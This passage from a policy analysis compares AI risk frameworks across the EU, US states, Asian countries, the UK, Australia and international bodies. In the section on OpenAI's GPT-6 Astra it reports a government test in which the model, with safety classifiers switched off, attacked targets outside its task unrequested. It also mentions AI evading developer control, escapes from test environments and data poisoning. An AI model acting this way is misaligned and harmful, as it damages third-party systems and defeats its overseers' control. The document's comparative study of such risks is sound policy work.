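- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The first and third items resemble two of the EU's four risks. The list omits manipulation, and its clause on cyberattacks is much narrower than the EU's. California's clause requires that meaningful human oversight be absent, so it would not cover a $2 billion attack on hospital networks in which a gang used a model at every step but directed the work itself. The EU's definition would cover that attack because it includes making such attacks easier for criminals. Both definitions would apply if an agent carried out the same attack on its own.

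The limit to a single incident also leaves out gradual harm. An unsupervised agent that defrauded 100,000 people of $20,000 each would also cause $2 billion in losses, but its developer could argue that these were 100,000 separate incidents.

California's law requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics. These include how the developer defines its thresholds, applies mitigations based on assessment results, and uses third parties to assess risks and mitigations. The only technical safeguard among the ten topics is cybersecurity for unreleased model weights. The law has no list of safety measures like the one in the EU code, so the developer chooses the thresholds, tests and safeguards. An analysis prepared for the California Assembly called the bill "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

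New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same ten topics as California's law. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California's law requires them to describe only how they approach it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can issue rules under the act.

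The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely following the definitions and structure of the other two laws. The main addition is that large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). No other state requires this. The framework and audit duties start later than most of the law (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives their start date as 1 January 2028.

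| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named risks | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | CBRN weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, evading control | Same as California | Closely follows California and New York |
| Who sets the thresholds | Developer, with a justification | Developer | Developer | Developer |
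| Listed safeguards | 8 examples of safety measures, 25 security measures | Security of unreleased weights | Security of unreleased weights | Cybersecurity, as a framework topic |
| Outside review | AI Office; external evaluators in most cases | No required audit | New state office; no required audit | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

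### OpenAI's Critical level and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for the cyber capabilities of the company's own models, High and Critical. In the April 2025 edition, a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

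OpenAI first treated a launch as High in February 2026, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). On 7 August it said it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the company also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. The safeguards therefore took effect while OpenAI was still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold.

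OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) made the designation official on 1 September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and business customers to follow. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, claims lead over Claude Fable 5.1 in coding* (2026).

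In this case, a Critical rating for cyber capabilities was paired with two safeguards, restricted access and refusals, both of which are on the EU's list of examples. They suit the risk of misuse by customers, since a criminal with an ordinary account should get a refusal while a vetted security researcher can still search for flaws. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak, so the strength of the safeguards will depend partly on how well OpenAI vets the people who join.

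Restricting which customers can use a model does less to prevent attacks that nobody requested. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports an experiment by Britain's AI Security Institute on a pre-release version of the model. The institute switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which detect harmful activity, and ran the model in a full simulation. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment does not show how often the released version would do this with its classifiers on. Capability thresholds are still incomplete, because a model that tends to attack networks uninvited needs different safeguards from one that is only able to attack them. The EU code lets signatories include such tendencies in their tiers, but only in addition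 to capabilities.

### Manipulation: no agreed threshold

Developers disagree on whether manipulation needs a threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities that its Preparedness Framework tracks. Google DeepMind added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation that September (Flynn, King and Dragan). The EU code, published in July 2025, requires every signatory to define at least one measurable tier for manipulation.

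Measurable tiers are harder to define for manipulation than for cyberattacks. In a hacking test, the model either breaks into the target or does not, and the developer can compare its work with the hours a human expert would need. Persuasion tends to have a small effect on each person, and the damage depends on how many people the messages reach.

Suppose that in an experiment, a model's messages change the voting intention of 2 in every 100 readers. If the effect were the same outside the laboratory, a campaign that reached 5 million voters would change 100,000 votes. Whether this is a severe risk depends on the size of the electorate, how close the election is and what the opposing campaign is doing, none of which is a property of the model. A risk tier based only on the experiment would be the same for a town council election and a national referendum.

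The same ability can also persuade people to get vaccinated, so a test has to distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion. The code's definition mentions "strategic distortion", deception and personalised targeting, but gives no way to test for the difference. A developer might measure how often a model uses false claims to persuade, but an accurate message that exploits someone's fears could still be manipulative.

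### Who can challenge a threshold

Critics can object that a threshold chosen by the developer is no real constraint. Under the cyber entry in METR's template, for example, one company could set its threshold at tasks of eight hours and another at forty. A model that can handle twelve-hour tasks would then trigger identity checks at the first company and nothing at the second. Supporters of the current laws can reply that regulators and auditors will review these choices, but their ability to do so differs between jurisdictions.

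In California, both companies could comply. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its own framework or makes materially false statements about it, but the law sets no minimum for the thresholds. This may even encourage developers to make vague promises, which are harder to break. A company can also raise a threshold from eight hours to forty if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face these duties.

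Auditors in Illinois will be able to catch a company that ignores its own rules. The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to securities law because both require disclosure and leave the public to judge the product. Akerman reads the law as having auditors check whether a developer follows its stated protocols, and as not, on its face, letting the state decide which models are good or bad. An auditor could therefore report the first company for skipping identity checks, but would have no clear basis for telling the second that forty hours is too high.

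LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions rules on publishing audit results, which should at least make it easier for outsiders to compare companies. Another analysis for the California Assembly describes an earlier version of SB 53 that would have required similar audits every year, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no such requirement. In New York, the new office might use its rulemaking power to ask for more, but the act does not require it to approve thresholds.

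The reply is stronger in the EU, where a signatory must explain how its tiers keep the risk acceptable and give the AI Office its full framework within five business days of approving it. Its report on each model must include the test results, samples of the model's output, and the conditions under which the company's case for release would no longer hold. The second company would have to justify its forty hours in writing to the AI Office, which can compare them with its competitor's eight.

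Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and impose the fines in the table above. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through experts, and require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or order a recall. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

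Even these powers have limits. The AI Office receives the report on a model by the time of release, and sometimes up to 15 business days later, so it will often review a decision the company has already carried out. The code defines best practice as what providers of such models accept as best, which gives the industry some influence over the standard by which it is judged. The code also expects signatories to keep up with research beyond that standard, but an official needs considerable expertise to show that a company has fallen behind. In July 2025 the lead drafters recommended 100 staff for the Commission's AI safety unit and warned that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier.

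There is still a good reason not to write thresholds into law. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cyber capabilities in about seven months, faster than most legislatures can amend a statute. METR's warning about benchmarks also applies to governments as much as to companies. But a regulator could set thresholds outside the statute and update them as tests improve, much as the US government plans to do with its classified benchmark for cyber capabilities.

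## Singapore, Japan, India, the United Kingdom and Australia: frameworks built on principles

These five countries organize their frameworks into chapters on principles, such as fairness, or practices, such as testing. Each chapter covers many risks, so a company that looks up one risk will rarely find a list of measures next to it. The company has to read the whole text and decide which measures suit its problem. All of these frameworks are voluntary.

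| Framework | Latest edition | Chapters follow | Kind of pairing | A risk without its own measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, AI Guidelines for Business | 1.2, 31 March 2026 | Ten principles and three kinds of company | Group | Energy use |
| Singapore, generative AI | 30 May 2024 | Nine areas of action | Mostly group, implied by the wording | Poor explainability |
| Singapore, agentic AI | 1.5, 20 May 2026 | Four groups of measures | Mostly general | Biased actions by agents |
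| India, AI Governance Guidelines | 5 November 2025 | Six pillars | Mostly general | Disruption of the AI supply chain |
| United Kingdom, cross-sector principles | March 2023 | Five principles | General | Disinformation |
| United Kingdom, AI cyber security code | 31 January 2025 | Thirteen principles over a system's life | General, with some direct pairings | Outside its scope: harms other than security |
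| Australia, Guidance for AI Adoption | 21 October 2025 | Six practices | General | No fixed list of risks |

Japan is the best place to start, because its ministries have published their own table of links between risks and measures.

### Japan: from risks to principles to tasks

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry issued *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026) on 31 March. The main part sets out ten principles: human-centred AI, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation. An appendix explains how to put them into practice. *Japan's AI Guidelines for Business* (Minoda, 2026) calls the guidelines a "living document" because the ministries keep updating them.

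The appendix, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版） 別添（付属資料）* (2026), describes 21 examples of risk. Technical risks, such as data poisoning and hallucination, mainly concern AI systems themselves. Societal risks, such as fraud and job losses, existed before AI, but AI can now also cause or amplify them. The *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2* (2026) divides these two classes into seven smaller groups, including risks to economic activity and to the information space.

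The ministries first match each risk to one or more principles, then list what developers, providers and business users should each do under those principles. A provider builds AI into a system or service, and a business user uses AI in its own work. The rows below paraphrase part of the ministries' table. The row on bias comes from the ministries' briefing of 12 March 2026.

| Risk | Principles | Developer | Provider | Business user |
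|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased or inconsistent output | Human-centred AI; fairness | Look for bias in data and algorithms | Look for bias in the system's components and data | Look for bias in inputs and prompts |
| Leaks of confidential information | Security | Build in security; follow new developments | Build in security; deal with vulnerabilities | Apply security measures |
| Financial loss | Safety | Take care of people, property and the environment; design for proper use | Reduce risks to people, property and the environment; support proper use | Use the system properly and safely |
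| Disinformation | Human-centred AI; safety; education | As for financial loss, and train on suitable data | As for financial loss | As for financial loss |
| Unemployment | Human-centred AI; education and reskilling | None | None | None |
| Energy use | Human-centred AI (sustainability) | None | None | None |

The division by company is useful because different people can cause the same failure. The appendix describes an employer that trains a model on its past hiring decisions to help screen applications. The employer's AI department is the developer, its systems and staff development departments are the provider, and its recruiters are the business users. If the model undervalues women, the cause could be the past hiring decisions, the way the system combines its data, or a recruiter's prompt, and the table gives each group its own part to check. The EU's AI Act places most duties for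 such a tool on the provider.

These are group pairings, and some of the groups are very broad. The tasks for financial loss and disinformation are almost identical, although a fake video and a damages claim have little in common. Edition 1.2 added a new kind of financial loss, the cost to a company when attackers use AI to destroy its internal systems, but the table still matches financial loss only to safety. Security measures would do more against such an attack.

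The row on democracy has a similar problem, because its tasks concern privacy. They fit one of the appendix's examples, an election campaign that used data from a personality quiz to target voters, but not another, deepfakes of rival candidates. The tasks relevant to deepfakes are under disinformation. The ministries acknowledge that principles other than the ones they list may be relevant to a risk.

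### Risks with a principle but no task

At least seven of the 21 risks come with no task for any of the three kinds of company. They are unemployment, energy use, the concentration of data and profits, filter bubbles, loss of diversity, the repetition of existing biases, and AI that gives advice for which the law requires a licence. All seven fall under the principles of human-centred AI, education or fair competition, for which the ministries wrote no company-specific tasks. According to a note in the appendix, companies should still follow a principle even where their cell in the table is empty.

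The principle includes a recognisable measure for unemployment, retraining workers. For energy use, it gives only the goal of "ensuring sustainability", which a company could accept without changing anything, so energy use is best counted as unpaired. The ministries say that some of the risks need a response from society as a whole, and that a company need not address every one immediately. That is reasonable for unemployment, but a developer has considerable control over how much electricity it uses to train a model.

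The appendix comes with a worksheet that turns the principles into questions. Under human-centred AI, for example, a company must consider whether it has taken the necessary measures against excessive reliance on AI, including automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily. The next columns are for the company's own approach and the date of its last review. The worksheet lists the risks, and the company fills in the countermeasures. A diligent company will match each risk to a measure that suits its business, but the format also allows a generic answer, such as "staff training", in every row.

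### Agents and loss of control in edition 1.2

Edition 1.2 is the first to define AI agents and physical AI, the Japanese term for embodied AI such as robots. One new risk is that an agent orders goods or deletes files against its user's intentions. The appendix classifies this risk as wrong output from hallucination, so the tasks listed for it in the table include training on suitable data and designing for proper use.

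The more useful measures are in the separate chapters for each kind of company. According to the briefing, providers should give agents only the permissions they need, restrict the tools and systems they connect to, and include a point where a person decides. Business users should regularly check the record of an agent's actions. Narrow permissions stop an agent from deleting files, whether a hallucination or an attack led it to try. The ministries advise readers of the table to consult these chapters too, but anyone who reads only the table will miss the best safeguard.

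The ministries also warn developers that if an auditor asks a language model why an agent made a certain decision, the model will give a plausible reason rather than describe how it reached the decision. A log of such answers would therefore be weak evidence of what went wrong.

Loss of control appears only in a footnote, which warns that agents could connect with other AI over the internet and become uncontrollable. The briefing shows that the ministries planned to keep "agentic AI", their term for such systems, to a footnote this year and add a definition and risks in later years. Another footnote says that people may be too slow to supervise fast interactions between AI systems, and suggests studying ways for the systems to monitor each other. So far, Japan has matched loss of control, which China includes among its main risks, only with this idea for research.

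The ministries also moved discriminatory output from the technical risks to the societal risks. They reasoned that whether an output is discriminatory depends on legal and ethical judgement as well as on how the system works. Biased output stayed among the technical risks, so the employer in the hiring example now has to check both categories, though fairness is one of the relevant principles in each.

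### Singapore: four groups of measures for agents

Singapore's May 2024 framework for generative AI has nine chapters: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance, safety and alignment research, and AI for the public good. Some of the titles suggest a risk. The chapter on content provenance, for instance, mainly addresses deepfakes and other misleading material, and the one on data covers personal information and copyright.

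The introduction to the same framework also mentions poor explainability, an older problem that generative AI makes worse, but no chapter is about explaining outputs. The closest measure is a label for models, similar to a food label, on which developers would disclose their data, testing and safeguards. A bank could use this label to choose a model, but not to tell a customer why the model turned down a particular application.

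Singapore's framework for AI agents, launched in January 2026, has four groups of measures. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists them as assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls and processes, and enabling end users to act responsibly. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that the framework also covers companies that use another firm's agents. Organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

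The January edition describes five kinds of harmful outcome: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. Computer Weekly also mentions automation bias, which affects the people who supervise agents. The framework does not arrange its measures under these risks, but a reader can match most of them:

| Risk | Measure that fits best | Group |
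|---|---|---|
| Erroneous actions | Test how the agent carries out tasks and uses tools | Technical controls |
| Unauthorised actions | Limit permissions; require approval at important points | Limits set in advance; human accountability |
| Biased or unfair actions | None specific to bias; general testing and monitoring | Technical controls |
| Data breaches | Limit the data the agent can reach | Limits set in advance |
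| Disruption to connected systems | Limit tools; introduce the agent gradually and monitor it | Limits set in advance; technical controls |
| Automation bias | Train supervisors and check that their oversight works | Human accountability |

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to order supplies. The agent can spend up to 5,000 Singapore dollars per order, needs a manager's approval for anything larger, and may buy only from approved suppliers. These limits work well against a mistaken order for a million gloves, but they don't prevent the agent from consistently favouring large suppliers over equally good small ones, because each of those orders is within its permissions. The hospital would have to compare hundreds of orders to find this bias, and it could not tell from the four groups' titles that it should.

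Most of Singapore's measures for AI agents work even when a company has not correctly identified the risk. A spending limit, for example, reduces the damage from a hallucinated order, a hacked agent or a badly worded instruction. When companies do not yet know how a new technology will fail, such broad measures may protect them better than a detailed list of risks and remedies.

### India: the risk assessment still to come

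The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), group their recommendations under six pillars. Risk mitigation is only one of them, alongside infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, accountability, and institutions.

The guidelines describe six classes of risk: malicious use, bias and discrimination, failures of transparency, systemic risks, loss of control, and threats to national security. "Systemic" here refers to disruption of the AI supply chain, for example from geopolitical instability or a few companies dominating the market. The term has a different meaning in EU law.

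These classes are provisional. The ministry recommends that India develop its own framework for assessing and classifying risks, based on evidence of harm in the country. Foreign lists may be a poor guide to such harm. For instance, a speech system that works well in English and Hindi could exclude speakers of smaller languages from a public service, a risk that a European or American list would give little prominence.

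Different bodies handle risk classification, testing and enforcement. According to the law firm JSA (2025), an expert committee advises the government's AI Governance Group on matters such as risk classification. The AI Safety Institute assesses risks, runs safety tests and drafts standards. Sector regulators, such as the central bank and the insurance authority, enforce the rules in their own fields.

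In the meantime, most of the proposed measures are general. They include voluntary industry commitments, a national database of AI incidents, ways for people to complain, and technical designs that build legal requirements into a system. The guidelines also discuss a more specific measure against deepfakes, content authentication, but they do so under policy and regulation rather than risk mitigation. They list no measure against supply-chain disruption under risk mitigation either. Subsidised computing power, part of the infrastructure pillar, might reduce India's dependence on a few foreign companies, but the guidelines don't make that connection.

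The Indian government's Press Information Bureau (2025) says the guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems. This wording resembles the EU's high-risk tier, but India has not yet settled how to classify risks. Until it does, a lender depends on the central bank to tell it whether its credit model is high-risk and what restrictions would follow.

### United Kingdom: principles for regulators, threats for engineers

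The British government's white paper of March 2023 sets out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Existing regulators apply these principles under their current powers. The government asked the main regulators to publish their plans by the end of April 2024.

For the hiring tool, fairness would concern at least two regulators. The Information Commissioner's Office deals with applicants' personal data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission deals with discrimination. Both had experience with recruitment long before employers used AI for it. The countermeasures come from their guidance and the laws they enforce, so the white paper itself contains only general pairings of risks and countermeasures.

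This approach works less well for risks that belong to no one sector. The white paper warns that AI-generated disinformation could weaken trust in democratic institutions, but none of the five principles is about the truth of public information, and no regulator has general responsibility for it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has powers over online platforms, but much political disinformation is legal. Labelling AI content could fall under the transparency principle, but people who deliberately spread disinformation are unlikely to label it.

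The Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI is much narrower. The UK government published this voluntary code in January 2025. Its 13 principles are arranged by the stages of a system's life, from design to disposal. Most are ordinary security practices, such as protecting infrastructure, checking suppliers and installing updates.

Some provisions name the threat they address, most clearly those on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in training data. Developers who train on public data should record where and when they obtained it, because they may discover the poisoning only after training and need to know which data to remove. Operators should analyse their logs for changes in a model's behaviour, which the code says poisoning can cause.

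The code can be this specific partly because security engineers start from an attacker with a known method and can place a measure at each step of the attack. Unfair treatment and loss of trust in elections do not follow such a sequence, so the code's format would be hard to apply to the white paper's risks.

### Australia: a company's own list of risks

Australia's National AI Centre published its Guidance for AI Adoption in October 2025. It replaced the ten guardrails in the previous year's voluntary standard with six practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts and plan for them, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. The guidance has a short version for organisations new to AI and a longer one for technical staff and those with more complex uses.

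Each organisation identifies the harms its own system could cause and applies the six practices to them, instead of working from a fixed list of risks. The guidance therefore pairs risks with countermeasures only in general terms, and it makes little sense to search it for a risk without a countermeasure. If a clinic's chatbot encourages emotional dependence and nobody at the clinic thinks of this, the clinic's records will omit the risk, and outside readers will be unable to find the omission.

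The Australian government considered mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI in 2024. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 instead relied mainly on existing laws, so for now the guidance has no binding version.

### Flexibility and hidden gaps

Principles are easy to extend to new technology. Japan published edition 1.1 in March 2025 and a year later had added agents and robots without changing its ten principles. Principles also let a company match its effort to the size of a risk. The Japanese ministries warn that excessive precautions raise costs and cancel out the benefits of AI, and that refusing to use AI until it is free of risk is itself a risk.

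Supporters of India's approach emphasise speed. One told DW that a financial start-up in Bengaluru could deploy an AI underwriting model faster under voluntary safeguards than under the EU's mandatory risk classification. The comparison is fair in principle because the EU lists credit scoring as high-risk. But the EU's duties for such models do not apply until December 2027, so the difference may be small for now. A faster release also does not show whether the model treats borrowers fairly.

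Some evidence suggests that companies find principles useful. The Japanese ministries report in a draft user guide from March 2026 that companies use the guidelines to get an overview of AI risks, write internal rules and prepare checklists. However, these comments come from companies that already use the guidelines, so they leave out those that gave up on them or never tried them.

The main weakness of frameworks built on principles is that missing measures are hard to notice, since a principle such as safety or human-centred AI seems to cover almost anything. Japan's ministries drew up a table, so readers can see that the cells for energy use are empty. The British white paper has no such table, so readers can find the gap on disinformation only by checking each principle and then each regulator's powers.

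Matching risks to countermeasures also takes expertise that small organisations often lack. A large bank can employ people to turn "fairness" into tests for its credit model, while a town council with one computer specialist may not know how to do this. During the latest revision, members of the Japanese government's expert groups wanted the guidelines to suit local authorities and small companies, and some suggested that concrete examples of risks and countermeasures would help businesses plan. The ministries responded with more detailed descriptions of risks, the draft user guide and plans for a simple chatbot that answers questions about the guidelines.

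A government can link risks to countermeasures in a table and still keep its principles. Japan's table keeps all ten and leaves companies free to choose their measures. Such a table needs regular updates, and Japan's row on financial loss is already out of date. Singapore could make one for agents fairly easily, because its framework lists only a few risks and four groups of measures. India would first have to finish classifying risks.

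## International reports, codes and standards

Countries that have not finished classifying AI risks, such as India, can start from an international text, though none of the main ones is binding. The International AI Safety Report is written for policymakers, the Hiroshima code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and the ISO standards for any organisation that builds or uses AI. HUDERIA, a method from the Council of Europe, is for companies and public bodies that want to know how a system could affect people's rights. Only the International AI Safety Report has a separate set of measures for every risk it covers.

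### The International AI Safety Report 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition of a series that governments launched after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The nominators include China but not the United States.

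The report covers eight risks in three classes. Malicious use means deliberately using AI to do harm. Malfunctions are failures of the AI system itself. Systemic risks result from the widespread use of AI in society and the economy.

| Class | Risk | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and crime | Watermarks; detection tools; output filters; removing sexual content from training data |
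| Malicious use | Influence and manipulation | Training models to be truthful; monitoring output; teaching people about AI |
| Malicious use | Cyberattacks | Blocking known attackers; detecting requests for malware; AI tools for defenders |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical weapons | Training models to refuse; excluding data on pathogens; screening orders for synthetic DNA |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable output and actions | Training on difficult inputs; supplying facts from a database; trials in a sandbox |
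| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Examining a model's internal workings; monitoring its written reasoning; safety cases |
| Systemic risks | Labour market impacts | Pacing deployment; developing AI that creates new tasks for workers; tracking jobs and wages |
| Systemic risks | Loss of human autonomy | Making people accountable for decisions; testing staff for over-reliance on AI |

Saeri and colleagues found no mapping of measures to risks in the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The 2026 edition pairs them directly, with a part called "Mitigations" under each of its eight risks.

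Some of these pairings are much easier to act on than others. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which works even if the customer used an open model without safeguards. In the labour market, developers are supposed to favour AI that complements workers, but Bengio and colleagues warn that it is often hard to predict whether a system will complement workers or replace them. They mention retraining only as a gap in the evidence, because studies of it have had mixed results.

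The report's measures for loss of control are incomplete by its own analysis. The report identifies three conditions for such a scenario: an AI system has the necessary capabilities, tends to use them harmfully, and operates in an environment that gives it the opportunity. The "Mitigations" part deals mainly with preventing or detecting harmful tendencies. It omits limits on a system's access and permissions, which would reduce its opportunities, even though the report calls such limits safeguards elsewhere in the section and Singapore and Japan both recommend them for agents.

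A separate chapter on risk management sorts measures by type. It covers organisational practices (such as incident reporting), technical safeguards, problems particular to open-weight models, and ways to make society more resilient. Many of these measures apply to several risks. The chapter favours "defence-in-depth", which means using several layers of safeguards because any one can fail.

### A mandate to inform

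The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations. Its section on each risk ends with the challenges for policymakers, which usually involve a trade-off. For loss of control, for example, keeping AI out of critical settings may reduce its benefits, while allowing it there may increase the risk if safeguards are inadequate.

The report therefore lists measures that researchers have proposed or tried, often with a note on their weaknesses. For example, it includes watermarks as a measure for AI-generated content, even though skilled people can remove them. The table above summarises research and does not give advice, so a ministry that wanted to copy it into a national framework would first have to decide which measures are good enough to recommend.

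The report calls the difficulty of that decision an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may adopt measures that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, people may be harmed. The evidence can also go out of date quickly. The report draws on research published before December 2025 and judges that AI systems at that time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. By September 2026, TC260 was already citing reports of escapes from test environments.

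The eight risks are also too narrow to serve as a complete national list. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as well, but the new one focuses on "emerging risks" from the most capable general-purpose AI. It is meant to complement work on broader social effects by others, such as a United Nations scientific panel.

### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* describes its results as the first AI policy package that G7 leaders agreed on. The package includes the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a voluntary text with eleven actions.

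The first action is to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout the life of an AI system. When organisations design tests and mitigation, they should pay attention to seven kinds of risk:

- easier access to CBRN weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- dangers to health and safety, including interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harm to individuals and communities, such as discrimination
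- threats to democratic values and human rights, such as disinformation
- a chain reaction that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community

All seven are matched as a group to testing, for example by red teams, followed by "appropriate mitigation" of whatever the tests reveal. Most of the other ten actions are general measures, such as monitoring systems after release, publishing reports on their capabilities and limits, and sharing information about incidents.

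The code also matches a few specific risks directly to countermeasures. Under the code, organisations should manage the quality of their training data to reduce harmful bias. To keep systems from revealing sensitive data, they could use privacy-preserving training methods, testing and fine-tuning. They should also store model weights in a secure environment with limited access to reduce the risk of theft or unsanctioned release. The seven kinds of risk include bias and privacy but not the theft of model weights.

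Another action is to develop watermarks or similar techniques so that users can recognise AI-generated content. This could help against disinformation, although the G7 does not name that risk there. No action specifically addresses self-replication or chain reactions. Chain reactions are particularly hard to find by testing one model. If 50 banks used the same model to manage their investments, a false news report could lead all 50 copies to sell at once. Each bank's test might show a sensible reaction to bad news, because the danger comes from many banks selling at the same time.

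### What companies report about the code

The G7 asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring whether organisations follow the code. In response, the OECD launched its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* on 7 February 2025. Organisations use it to describe their practices voluntarily. According to the *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the first responses, from 19 companies, appeared in April 2025. The first round eventually produced 25 reports.

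The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* is an early analysis of submissions from 20 organisations on topics including how they identify and manage risks. In a summary of the findings, the OECD (2025) reported that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help people understand how a model behaves.

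MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025) reports that larger companies tend to have more advanced methods for assessing systemic and society-wide risks, while smaller ones concentrate on specific risks and give information directly to clients in contracts. This fits the code's principle that action should be proportionate to the risk. For example, a small company selling invoice-reading software has little reason to test for weapons knowledge. But if 50 small companies build products on the same model, each may reasonably consider a chain reaction of failures outside its responsibility.

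These findings show that companies with very different methods can all report on the same code, but not that any company has a suitable measure for each of the seven kinds of risk. The organisations volunteered and described their own work, so the sample probably favours those with something good to report.

A more structured form would make it easier to see which measures companies use for which risks. According to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, participants suggested set response options, drop-down menus and separate modules for developers and deployers. Version 2.0 of the framework is also open to organisations that provide or deploy advanced AI. The next review will use reports received by 1 September 2026.

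### ISO standards: the organisation makes the match

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI. Dhiman calls it the first such standard that an organisation can be certified against.

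The standard lists 38 controls, its term for countermeasures, under nine objectives in one annex. Another annex lists sources of risk, such as a lack of explainability or model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions change. The standard does not match the controls to the sources of risk. The same source can lead to very different harm. For example, drift in a spam filter is a nuisance, but drift in a credit model can deprive people of loans they could repay.

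Each organisation therefore assesses its own risks and chooses controls to treat them. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 23894, gives guidance on managing AI risks, adapted from ISO's general risk management standard. ISO/IEC 42005 covers how to assess AI's effects on individuals, groups and society.

The organisation records its choice of controls in a statement of applicability. This document lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies including or excluding them. An invented line from a bank's statement might look like this:

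| Control | Included? | Justification | How the bank applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation and monitoring of AI systems | Yes | The credit model may become less accurate as incomes and prices change | Compare predicted and actual defaults every month; review the model if they differ by more than two percentage points |

The line pairs model drift directly with monthly monitoring. The bank took the control from ISO and IEC and supplied the risk, the frequency of the check and the two-point threshold itself.

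Because the statement is organised by control, an omitted control is easier to find than a risk with no control, which has no line of its own. If the bank's assessment also mentions customers becoming dependent on a chatbot for financial advice, but the bank does nothing about that risk, an auditor can discover the gap only by comparing the assessment with the statement. Outsiders usually can't make this comparison because companies rarely publish either document in full.

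Certification typically lasts three years, with annual audits. It covers how an organisation manages AI, so it does not show that a particular product is safe or lawful. Dhiman points out that the standard leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to the context, contracts and the law. Any country can therefore use the standard, but two certified companies may have made quite different decisions about the same risk.

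### HUDERIA: from a right to a mitigation plan

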